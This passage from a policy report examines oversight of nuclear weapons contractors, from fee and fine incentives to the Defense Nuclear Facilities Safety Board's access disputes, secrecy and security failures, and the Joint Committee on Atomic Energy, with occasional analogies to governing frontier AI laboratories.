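In 1988 Congress added a substitute for liability by letting the department fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. The maximum was $100,000 a day for each violation and has since risen with inflation. Contractors must pay these fines out of their own money. But Congress exempted seven operators by name, including the University of California at Los Alamos and AT&T, which ran Sandia without a fee. The university therefore risked only a small fee until 2006.

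Congress ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005, but limited a nonprofit's fines in any year to its fee for that year. For-profit operators have no such limit. If Triad counts as a nonprofit under the law, it could have been fined at most about $47 million in 2024.

Fines can work better than liability in one respect, because the department can impose them before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the company with the worn valve would lose $10 million of its fee by stopping for repairs. At the original maximum of $100,000 a day, a fine would reach $10 million after 100 days if inspectors were certain to discover the violation. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would take 1,000 days to reach that amount.

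Under its enforcement policy, the department tries to improve those odds by reducing fines for contractors that promptly report their own violations. The reduction encourages reporting only if the contractor believes inspectors might otherwise find the problem. After the 2014 accident, the department formally cited both contractors but imposed none of the fines that Congress had designed for such cases, because it had already cut their fees.

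### Whether profit was to blame

Former officials gave several reasons why the for-profit model disappointed at Los Alamos. Robert Kuckuck, the last director under the university's old contract, told Physics Today that industry "did not send its A team". He added that none of the industrial managers he had watched arrive saw a career for themselves there. Another former official said the scientists quickly realised they could wait for these managers to rotate out.

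Przybylek thought the fee had done harm. The consortium's profit margin added about 3% to the laboratory's budget, and NNSA officials felt they had to justify paying it, so they supervised the work more closely. If he is right, the larger fee worsened the micromanagement criticized in the 2014 and 2015 reviews. His criticism is more credible because he had designed the contract and might have had reason to defend it.

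Livermore's history complicates the case against profit. In 2007 the government hired a group nearly identical to the one running Los Alamos, again including Bechtel and the University of California, to manage Livermore for a fee of $45.5 million a year, as Physics Today's *LLNL contract* (2007) reported. Livermore had no comparable accident. Jacobson's *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014* (2015) reported that NNSA praised Livermore's managers for turning their laboratory around in 2014, while it was cutting the Los Alamos fee by 90%. But Livermore also had less dangerous work to manage, since it had shipped out most of its weapons-usable plutonium by 2012.

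Los Alamos alone cannot settle the question, because serious accidents are so rare that their number reveals little about an operator. An operator with a 3% chance of a major accident each year has a 31% chance of at least one in 12 years, about as long as the consortium ran the laboratory. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance rises to 72%. A single accident in 12 years is therefore plausible for both a fairly safe operator and a much more dangerous one. Triad's eight years without a comparable accident are no more informative, because even an operator with a 10% yearly risk would have a 43% chance of avoiding one for that long.

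The operators also had different jobs. After the accident, the department moved the clean-up of old waste at Los Alamos to a separate contract, so Triad never took over the programme that produced the drum. The government changed operators after bad years, and some improvement would be likely after an unusually bad period whoever took over. The university's problems before 2006 show that an operator can run a laboratory badly even without the prospect of a large profit.

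The record rules out the strongest claim for the 2006 contract, that putting tens of millions of dollars at risk would be enough to make an operator careful. Fees of this size would probably have even less effect on a frontier AI company. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was about a thousand times what Triad earned in 2024. Such a company might care much more about keeping its access to the project's computing power or to government customers, which officials could make conditional on its safety record.

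### Lobbying for the Sandia contract

The threat of losing a contract can also encourage an operator to lobby politicians instead of improving its performance. In 1993 Martin Marietta, a defence company that became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995, took over Sandia from AT&T and ran the laboratory through a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation. As its contract neared expiry, the subsidiary wanted an extension without competition. In late 2014 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that it had used federal money to lobby for one between 2009 and 2011, according to POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. The inspector general found that Sandia officials had also used government money for lobbying in 1998 and 2003. The law forbids contractors to spend federal funds on lobbying for federal contracts.

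In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay nearly $4.8 million to settle the Justice Department's claims, without a finding of liability. The settlement was small compared with a contract to run a laboratory that spent more than $2 billion a year. For 2014, the year the inspector general reported the lobbying, the company received 93% of its $9.8 million incentive fee. POGO, a watchdog group, had urged the government to pay none of it.

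Los Alamos lost 90% of its fee in the same year. The difference is partly reasonable, because the drum closed a national repository and the lobbying endangered nobody. But lobbying can weaken the government's main leverage, its ability to replace the operator. The government extended Sandia Corporation's contract several times before the company eventually lost the laboratory to Honeywell in an open competition.

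### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain went further and removed the private operator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains the warheads for British submarines, mainly at two sites in Berkshire. The government owned the sites, but private contractors managed them from 1993. A consortium took over in 2000 under a contract whose term was eventually extended to 25 years. By 2020 its members were Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. The government also held a golden share in AWE plc, the company that employed the staff.

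Large building projects had gone badly. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that the forecast cost of a new warhead assembly plant had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion and that the plant was more than six years late. It blamed much of this on the Ministry of Defence, whose contracts had left the government to pay most of the extra cost. The consortium therefore had little incentive to control spending, much as the Los Alamos consortium had little incentive to prevent an accident at someone else's repository.

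In November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the government would end the contract early. AWE plc returned to state ownership on 1 July 2021. The ministry said direct ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE and give it more control over a growing programme, which included a replacement warhead announced earlier in 2020. It did not present the change as a punishment.

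The change was easier than it would have been in most companies because AWE plc already employed the workforce, so the government could take over its shares without rehiring thousands of people. AWE kept its own board and could still buy expertise from private firms. Przybylek had recommended a similar arrangement for Los Alamos, with an enduring company running the laboratory regardless of who held the contract.

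State ownership ended the payment of profits to private shareholders, but the government still relies on AWE's managers to tell it about delays and faults. It also cannot threaten to give the contract to a rival unless it brings private operators back. Five years is too short to judge the results, especially since the work has grown.

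## Independent safety oversight of contractors

The officials who judge a laboratory's safety usually also want its output, whether the operator is a university, a company or the state. The Department of Energy agreed to a June 2014 deadline for moving waste out of Los Alamos, then graded how safely its contractor had worked to meet it. Congress has twice tried to separate safety oversight from production. In 1974 it gave commercial reactors their own regulator but left out the weapons sites. In 1988 it created an outside board for the weapons sites, but the board can only advise.

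### Promoter and regulator in one agency

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme from the Army in 1947. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors. Any expensive safety requirement could therefore slow the growth of an industry that the same five commissioners were supposed to encourage.

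This conflict affected what the commission told the public. In 1957 the Brookhaven laboratory estimated for the commission that a very severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1965 an update had found that the larger reactors then planned could do much more damage, but the commission did not release it until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, some of the commission's experts testified that they doubted its proposed rules. These events made the commission's assurances hard to believe, which hurt both promotion and regulation, although they do not prove that the reactors were dangerous.

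The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing commercial reactors, and the weapons work went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. With few exceptions, the new regulator had no authority over weapons sites. The government agency in charge of those sites was still their owner, customer and safety regulator, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking its work.

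### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium pits for nuclear weapons from 1952. Rockwell International ran it from 1975 until the end of 1989. The arms build-up of the 1980s made the plant's output urgent because the country had no other large pit factory. Congress's auditors found in 1989 that Rockwell's award fees did not adequately reflect the plant's environmental, safety and health problems.

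One of those problems was waste handling. Workers mixed sludge from evaporation ponds with cement to make blocks called "pondcrete", but some blocks never hardened properly and leaked on an outdoor storage pad. The plant also stored hazardous waste without the required permits and violated its water permit.

The department knew about much of this. It had argued that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants until a court ruled against it in 1984. In an internal memo in July 1986, a department official called some of the waste facilities at Rocky Flats "patently illegal". An FBI agent quoted the memo in his application for a search warrant, and on 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant.

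In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million, less than it had earned in award fees during the violations. Prosecutors did not substantiate the most dramatic allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night. They charged no individuals, partly because they believed the department's own culture had encouraged the violations. In 1993 a House subcommittee criticised the prosecutors as too lenient.

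The department was badly placed to punish Rockwell for practices that its own officials had tolerated. The case depended on investigators from other agencies, who had no production targets to meet and could search the plant and prosecute. Congress added another outside check in 1992 by allowing states to fine federal sites for hazardous-waste violations. New Mexico used that power after the 2014 waste-drum accident.

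### The Safety Board's powers

By the time of the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (September 2025) explains that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led lawmakers to doubt that the department could keep its weapons sites safe without outside oversight. The waning of the Cold War also made it easier to put safety ahead of production.

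The board oversees about 100 facilities at ten active sites. It has around 110 staff, most of them in technical jobs, and resident inspectors at five of the sites. The inspectors' weekly reports are public, and Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* puts the fiscal 2025 total at 249. The Trump administration requested $45 million for the board in its next budget, slightly less than the fee Triad earned for running Los Alamos in 2024.

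By law the board has five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The department and its contractors must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.

The board cannot write rules, stop work or impose fines. DNFSB's *35th Annual Report to Congress* (2025) notes that the law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites. The board's main tool is a formal recommendation, which it must publish for comment. The secretary must reply in writing and may reject it. According to the Department of Energy (2026), a secretary who accepts a recommendation must carry out a plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress.

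This kind of advice is harder to ignore than a private memo because an official who rejects it has to give reasons that Congress, journalists and lawyers can read after an accident. But the department keeps the final say over weapons production, which is probably why it has accepted the arrangement more readily than full regulation. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nuclear safety at the department's sites. The department tried it at a few facilities in the late 1990s and then dropped it.

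### A recommendation at Pantex

The Pantex plant in Texas assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. A technician who trips or drops a tool could strike an exposed weapon. In the worst cases, the impact could set off the weapon's high explosives and scatter plutonium, or even cause a nuclear detonation.

For each such accident, the weapon's designers estimate the chance that the blow would cause a violent reaction. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-01* (2019) explains that if this chance is above one in a billion, the contractor must have a safety measure in place, however rare the blow is. The contractor had instead been multiplying this chance by the chance of the blow. For example, if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a technician falls onto a weapon, and a 1-in-a-million chance that the fall sets off the explosives, the combined chance is one in a billion a year, which looks small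 enough to ignore. But the chance of a fall depends on floors, fatigue and training, so it is easy to underestimate. A better-designed work stand might also remove the danger cheaply.

The board first complained about this in 2010:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | The board writes to NNSA about the multiplied probabilities and the risk of falling technicians |
| 2011 | The contractor plans an upgrade of its safety analysis, due by the end of the 2015 fiscal year |
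| 2013 | The contractor replaces the upgrade with an "improvement plan" |
| 2015–2016 | The contractor lists the problem as "ongoing", without a clear path to fixing it |
| 2017 | The contractor stops reporting progress on the problem |
| November 2017–March 2018 | The board's staff review five weapon types and find credible accidents without adequate safety measures |
| September 2018 | NNSA approves stopgaps, such as clearing tripping hazards at the start of a shift |
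| February 2019 | The board issues its formal recommendation |
| July 2019 | The department sends its plan, which it revises in June 2020 |
| January 2024 | NNSA reports that it has finished everything in the plan |
| December 2024 | The department briefs the board on how well the changes worked |
| January 2025 | The board closes the recommendation |

The board asked for temporary protection against the accidents it had identified, a search for similar gaps elsewhere at Pantex, equipment and procedures that would keep falls and blows from harming a weapon, higher standards for special tools, and better training for the people who write the safety analysis. There was also confusion over whether the department had accepted the recommendation. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reported that the board had given the department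 until late September to decide. NNSA (2019) replied that it had already accepted the recommendation in April.

The process took more than 14 years. In the eight and a half years before the formal recommendation, the contractor wrote several plans and then stopped tracking the problem. After the recommendation, the department took just under six years to resolve it, and the board asked for evidence that the changes had worked before closing the case. The duty to respond publicly probably helped, although NNSA had approved the stopgaps five months before the recommendation. Pantex kept working on weapons throughout. The board's staff had found adequate safety measures for the vast majority of credible accidents, so the dispute was about the remaining gaps.

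The department can also reject a recommendation, as it did with DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019). In that document, the board complained that it had been raising concerns about the tritium facilities at Savannah River, in South Carolina, since 1992. The department had repeatedly improved safety measures there and then allowed them to be downgraded some years later. After the rejection, the board instead required a yearly progress report, but the one due in April 2026 did not arrive.

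### Who decides what the board may see

The right of access has been the most disputed part of the law. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the board. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the order, including documents about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety problems at its plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied changing their approach to safety.

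The board was poorly placed to resist. In 2017 its chairman had privately urged the White House to abolish it, and in 2018 outside reviewers blamed much of its poor performance on bad relations among its members. Congress supported the board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which limited the secretary's power to deny it access and confirmed that it could see deliberative documents if it kept them confidential. The department replaced the order in June 2020 and signed an agreement on access with the board in 2022.

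This settlement lasted about four years. The DNFSB (2025) told Congress in July 2025 that the department had not denied it anything in the previous six months. In January 2026 the DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal refusals. By July the DNFSB (2026) was reporting eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history".

Some of the denials followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials told field offices not to give the board draft safety standards or deliberative information. Staff who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to send it to headquarters and provide nothing in the meantime. The officials argued that the board was only advisory, that the law excluded the safety of weapons themselves from its functions, and that many buildings on weapons sites were not defence nuclear facilities. They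 also said the President and the secretary needed to protect confidential deliberations.

The department has a reasonable case for keeping the board out of weapon design and ordinary office buildings. But as the DNFSB (2026) pointed out in a letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, the clause that excludes weapons safety also gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work, which the memo left out. The law also requires access to whatever the board considers necessary, whereas under the department's approach the department would decide what the board needed to see. Outside evaluators at AI companies face a similar problem when the company sets the terms of their access.

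The board lost information closely tied to safety. NNSA stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular call on which NNSA sites discuss safety problems. It withheld schedules for subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. It also refused to share the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety-analysis rules for two storage projects at Pantex. Pantex uses electrical testers on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous. In March NNSA paused the board's review of these testers while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

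The department supplied more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, but that year ended in September 2025, before most of the new restrictions. The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the board's trouble getting unredacted reports, schedules and databases from the Nevada site.

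### A board with one member

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It has not been full since 2017, and it lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and again from January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October. This left Patricia Lee as the only member, and her term ends in October 2027. According to Exchange Monitor, President Trump had not nominated anyone to the board in his second term when Summers left. Lee was still signing the board's reports alone in July 2026.

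The law lets the board keep some of its powers for a year without a quorum. According to GAO, the board cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings after that. The year ended in January 2026, so the board can no longer force the department to answer in public. Its inspectors still work at the sites and its staff still send letters, but some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to reply. The board answered that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

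Slow appointments would threaten the board's quorum under any president. A member's five-year term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, and GAO found that the newest member had taken office nearly two years into hers. Because the five terms end in different years, two seats would always be vacant if every new member arrived two years late. The board would then have exactly the three members it needs for a quorum, and one resignation would leave it without one. Congress made this more likely in 2020 by barring most members from staying on after their terms, except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the aim had been to replace members who could not work together.

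Meanwhile the department was rewriting its safety rules. Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reported in June that the department was reviewing about 80 internal orders to speed up weapons work. In May it had added expiry dates to several of its regulations. The board had asked for draft changes to the main radiation-protection rule and for a memo on removing the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", but the department provided neither. The department had also stopped using its established system for commenting on draft directives, which let the board and the department's own safety experts object.

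Critics see these changes as connected. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says Project Velocity appears intended to weaken safety rules and oversight. Officials may instead want to remove rules that reviewers have called burdensome for decades. Some of the old rules probably deserved to be removed. An outside board could have helped identify which ones, but the department withheld the drafts the board would have needed.

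### The President's power to remove officials

Even a full board might not be safe from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Congress had allowed their removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so the officers who use that power must answer to him, and they do so only if he can remove them. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules for private companies, judges cases and sues in the government's name. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution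 does not mention removal and that presidents had lived with independent agencies for more than a century. They also objected that the majority had made an exception for the Federal Reserve without a convincing reason.

The Court ruled only on the FTC. The Safety Board does none of the three things that made the FTC executive, so Congress may still be able to protect the Board's members from removal. But that protection would be uncertain, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

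Under the ruling, an overseer that could order a private AI company to stop a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss its members. It would have a better chance of independence if it could only inspect and report. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority as saying that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO, for example, works for Congress, and the President cannot dismiss its head. But the Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a safety inspector modelled on GAO could not give orders.

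The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still influence commissions by requiring a quorum, because the Senate could then stop them from acting by refusing to confirm new members. At the Safety Board, the quorum rule has instead helped the executive, because the President could take away the board's power to make recommendations by leaving its seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

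### The laboratory directors' yearly letters

The weapons laboratories have another way to protect technical judgment, which relies on insiders. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. When President Clinton backed a complete test ban three years later, he established a yearly assessment of whether the weapons were still safe and reliable without tests. Congress wrote the process into law in 2002. It works as follows:

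1. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each assess the weapons for which their laboratory is responsible, and say whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The head of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, makes a separate assessment.
2. At each laboratory, a "red team" of experts challenges the technical work, and the director's report summarises its findings.
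3. The directors send their reports to the energy and defence secretaries.
4. The secretaries must pass the reports to the President unchanged, though they may add their own comments and conclusions.
5. The President forwards the reports to Congress.

The directors work for contractors whose fees and contracts depend on the department, so they have reason to avoid embarrassing it. The process reduces this pressure in two ways. The secretaries cannot edit a report, so anyone who wants to soften it has to persuade the director before it is sent. And because every director must answer the same question every year, a director with bad news does not have to raise it unprompted. The head of a state-backed AI laboratory could be required to report in the same way on whether the laboratory's safeguards could control its newest model.

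The letters also have weaknesses. They are largely classified, so the public cannot compare them with what officials say. They cover the weapons, not the safety of the people who make them. The laboratories judge their own designs, and they may benefit from finding problems that bring in more research money. Officials have repeatedly announced that no test was needed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a director ever toned down a warning to reach that conclusion.

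### Whether the board slows the work

Weapons officials have long complained that safety oversight slows production, but most of the complaints concern the department's own rules and inspectors. There is little public evidence on how much delay the board itself causes. The board cannot stop work, and Pantex stayed open throughout the dispute over falling technicians. But department staff have to spend time answering its requests, preparing briefings and writing plans. The board can also be inefficient. By the end of 2024, almost 60% of its internal directives were overdue for review.

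The benefits are just as hard to measure. The board kept a known weakness at Pantex from being forgotten as one plan after another was abandoned. But it had overseen both Los Alamos and the waste repository for years before the drum burst in 2014, and it did not catch the mistake in time.

Rocky Flats shows that weak oversight can also stop production. The plant suspended pit production in late 1989 and never resumed it. Safety was one reason, but the Cold War was also ending, and in 1992 President George H.W. Bush cancelled further production of the warhead that needed the pits. Reviews before the planned restart, including some that the board requested, also took time. The country has had no large pit factory since, and Los Alamos is still building up replacement capacity more than 35 years later.

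A rough calculation suggests that the board does not have to prevent many accidents to justify its cost. Estimates of the cost of the 2014 accident ranged from $640 million to more than $2 billion. At $45 million a year, the board would pay for itself by preventing one accident of that size every 14 to 44 years. If the department spent another $45 million a year responding to the board, it would have to prevent one every 7 to 22 years. These figures leave out the deaths that a worse accident could cause and the cost of any delay to weapons work, for which there seems to be no reliable estimate.

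## Secrecy, security failures and legislative oversight

When the Department of Energy withheld documents from the Safety Board in 2026, the board knew what to ask for because its inspectors work at the sites. Most people outside a secret programme lack that knowledge. A federal commission made this point in its 1997 report, *Secrecy*, which described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know.

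Secrecy makes it harder for the state to find out what its operators are doing. In an open project, a journalist, a rival, a victim's doctor or a lawsuit may reveal a fault. Classification shuts out most of these sources and leaves insiders, who may have reasons to keep quiet. The official who decides whether to classify a document may also be the one it would embarrass. That official can cite national security, and nobody without a clearance can check whether that is the real reason.

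### The radiation experiments

American officials used secrecy in this way to protect themselves from the consequences of medical research. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate Cold War experiments, including one in which doctors had injected plutonium into unsuspecting hospital patients. He ordered federal agencies to open their files, including secret ones. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995), the committee counted nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974.

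Most of the experiments probably hurt no one, because the researchers used small tracer doses much like those in use today. Studies that gave radioactive iodine to children exposed about 500 people to more than minimal risk, and the committee estimated that these studies would cause 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer. Uranium miners, whom the government studied as they worked, fared far worse. At least several hundred died of lung cancer after breathing radon at levels known to be hazardous. The government neither required the mines to install ventilation nor adequately warned the men.

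The committee found that officials kept information about the experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and a public misunderstanding that might endanger their programmes. Its full *ACHRE Report* traces this to 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to keep wartime experiments secret because of "adverse effects on public opinion" and possible "legal suits". At the time, the commission's officials were publicly saying that only national security justified secrecy. Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) reported that government doctors had not told some workers that they were ill, or that radiation was the likely cause. In a few cases, subjects and their families lost the chance to seek redress because of the concealment.

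Secrecy also undermined the government's own protections for patients, since researchers who did not know the rules could not follow them and patients who did not know them could not complain when doctors broke them. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told a few people that its researchers must obtain informed consent, in writing if a substance might be poisonous. The Advisory Committee found no evidence that the Commission routinely passed this requirement on to the researchers. In 1953 the defence secretary issued a Top Secret memo adopting the Nuremberg Code, which judges had drawn up after trying Nazi doctors. The Army issued an unclassified version four months later.

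The committee accepted that some of the secrecy was justified, but criticised officials for not planning for its end. Officials often kept too few records for people to learn later what they had been exposed to. In late 1993 GAO knew of 13 secret releases of radiation into the environment for research, but later searches found several hundred. A state-backed AI project that had to keep a dangerous test result secret for years could avoid this mistake by recording who ran the test and who was at risk, and by setting a date for someone outside the project to review the classification.

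### The 1999 espionage affair

The nuclear laboratories were also poor at keeping secrets from foreign spies. In early 1999 newspapers reported that China had stolen design information about the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, and that investigators suspected a leak from Los Alamos. In May a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him.

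Clinton had meanwhile asked his intelligence advisers to review security at the laboratories. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), led by former senator Warren Rudman, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days. It concluded that the evidence of espionage supported plausible inferences but not proof, and that the full damage might be unknowable. It was much more certain that security was weak. The laboratories had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost, some of their counterintelligence officers worked only part-time, and foreign scientists on temporary assignments had sometimes supervised employees with security clearances.

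The panel also explained why earlier reforms had failed. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force severely criticised security in December 1990, but its proposals had almost disappeared two years later, after a change of administration. A deputy secretary drew up new measures in 1996, but the department dropped them after he left.

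Rudman's panel proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or an independent one. Congress chose the first option in October 1999 and created the NNSA. By law, the agency's staff answer to their own administrator, who answers to the energy secretary. Other departmental officials may not give them orders. Clinton at first blurred this separation by asking the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to run the new agency as well. A separate administrator took over in mid-2000.

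The panel had warned that reshuffling offices "almost certainly will not be sufficient", because security depended mostly on the attitudes of the people who ran the laboratories each day. The warning soon looked justified when two hard drives vanished from a Los Alamos vault in mid-2000, prompting an FBI investigation. They later turned up behind a copying machine, according to POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*.

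Augustine and Mies (2014) told the Senate that the "NNSA experiment" had failed as Congress and the department had carried it out. The agency's new head, Frank Klotz, "categorically" rejected that judgment and said it was hurting recruitment (Jacobson, 2014). Augustine and Mies were judging the agency's management as a whole, so their verdict does not prove that security had failed to improve since 1999. But the new agency inherited the old laboratories, contractors and field offices, and another two serious security failures followed.

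### The missing disks of 2004

After the hard drives reappeared, Los Alamos introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets to track them. In July 2004 staff could not find two classified computer disks listed in the bar-code records. A laser accident then partly blinded a student. On 16 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work, and the energy secretary later suspended work with removable classified media at every departmental site.

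The department concluded in January 2005 that the two disks had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them, and a separate FBI investigation agreed, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*. Jerry Paul, the deputy head of NNSA, confirmed this to Congress that May in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

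The shutdown lasted more than six months for some of the most hazardous work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found neither the laboratory's cost estimate of $121 million nor NNSA's upper estimate of $370 million reliable, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. NNSA cut the University of California's fee by $5.8 million, as AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks that triggered Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) reported, and proposed to reject $14.3 million of the university's costs. Even if the university had paid both amounts, taxpayers would have borne more than 80% of the lower estimate.

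But the false alarm led to some useful work. Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and managers had to deal with over 400 of them before restarting the affected activities. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 or so into 20 vaults with specialist staff. This addressed the poor record-keeping better than reorganising the management would have, because the laboratory had fewer disks to lose and a few trained custodians can keep better records than hundreds of scientists.

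It did less to change how people worked. In March 2005, weeks after the laboratory reopened, an accident exposed three workers to plutonium as they cleaned a tank. Paul admitted that staff had signed off on about three safety commitments at that facility without meeting them. A new operator took over in June 2006. That October, police on a drug investigation found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken to a trailer.

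### The Y-12 break-in

At Y-12, which stores weapons-grade uranium, intruders reached the most sensitive building without any inside help. Before dawn on 28 July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists cut through three fences. They spray-painted the outer wall of the uranium store, splashed it with human blood and beat it with a hammer. The plant had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) described a series of failures:

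- A fixed camera that covered the place where they got in had been out of order for about six months.
- An officer using a movable camera failed to notice the protesters, although they appeared on the screen.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers.
- The first guard to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call, and noticed the protesters only when they came up to surrender.

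One contractor maintained the cameras and alarms while another supplied the guards. Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. Some officials told the inspectors that they could not press for repairs because NNSA relied on contractors to check themselves. One said he had been told not to report on how the contractors did their work. The plant had received high ratings for security, based on the contractors' own assessments.

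These officials were following the kind of advice reformers had long given, to leave methods to the contractor and judge the results. That approach works badly for security because break-ins are rare, and a badly guarded site that nobody has attacked has the same record as a well-guarded one. Officials can tell the two apart with realistic tests, but only if the guards don't know what is coming. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol car, according to the Inspector General.

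NNSA put the guards under the plant's main operator, so one contractor was responsible for both guards and equipment. The guard company lost its contract that autumn. The plant also repaired its cameras and started treating them as critical equipment. The reorganisation fixed one cause of the failure, but it did not settle how closely officials should check a contractor. GAO told Congress that September that recent reforms had made NNSA's site offices responsible for correcting faults found by independent inspectors. Those offices also had to keep work on schedule and within budget, which might influence how seriously they took a fault. Two years after the break-in, GAO said NNSA still had no "clear vision" for its security programme, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Critical of NNSA Lack of 'Vision' for Security After Y-12 Incident* (2014).

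### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress investigated all three failures, but its investigators had little power to make the laboratories change. In the ten years to 2005, the House subcommittee that questioned Paul held dozens of hearings on the department's management. "We are tired of having these hearings," said one member, Diana DeGette. The subcommittee could summon and embarrass officials, but other committees wrote the bills that authorised and paid for the weapons work.

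From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did both jobs. Congress created it in the same law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. In response, the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* judged that the committee had demanded information and attention from the executive in a way that "arguably has no equivalent today".

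The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the commission had to volunteer information without waiting to be asked. The committee employed its own staff with security clearances and could hire outside experts or borrow people from government agencies.

The Joint Committee also controlled atomic energy legislation. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write separate bills, which gives an agency that loses in one chamber a second chance in the other. The Joint Committee handled atomic energy bills for both chambers and could send them identical texts. If the chambers then passed different versions, its members usually negotiated the compromise. From the 1950s the commission needed the committee's support for new construction, and later for its whole budget, so a commissioner who misled the committee one year would have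 to ask it for money the next.

Some members used these powers aggressively. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", and the committee spent months investigating before its majority cleared him. But critics came to see the committee as an advocate for the nuclear programme. One of its chairmen, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The law that indemnified the nuclear industry is named after two other members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, later became one of the commission's five members.

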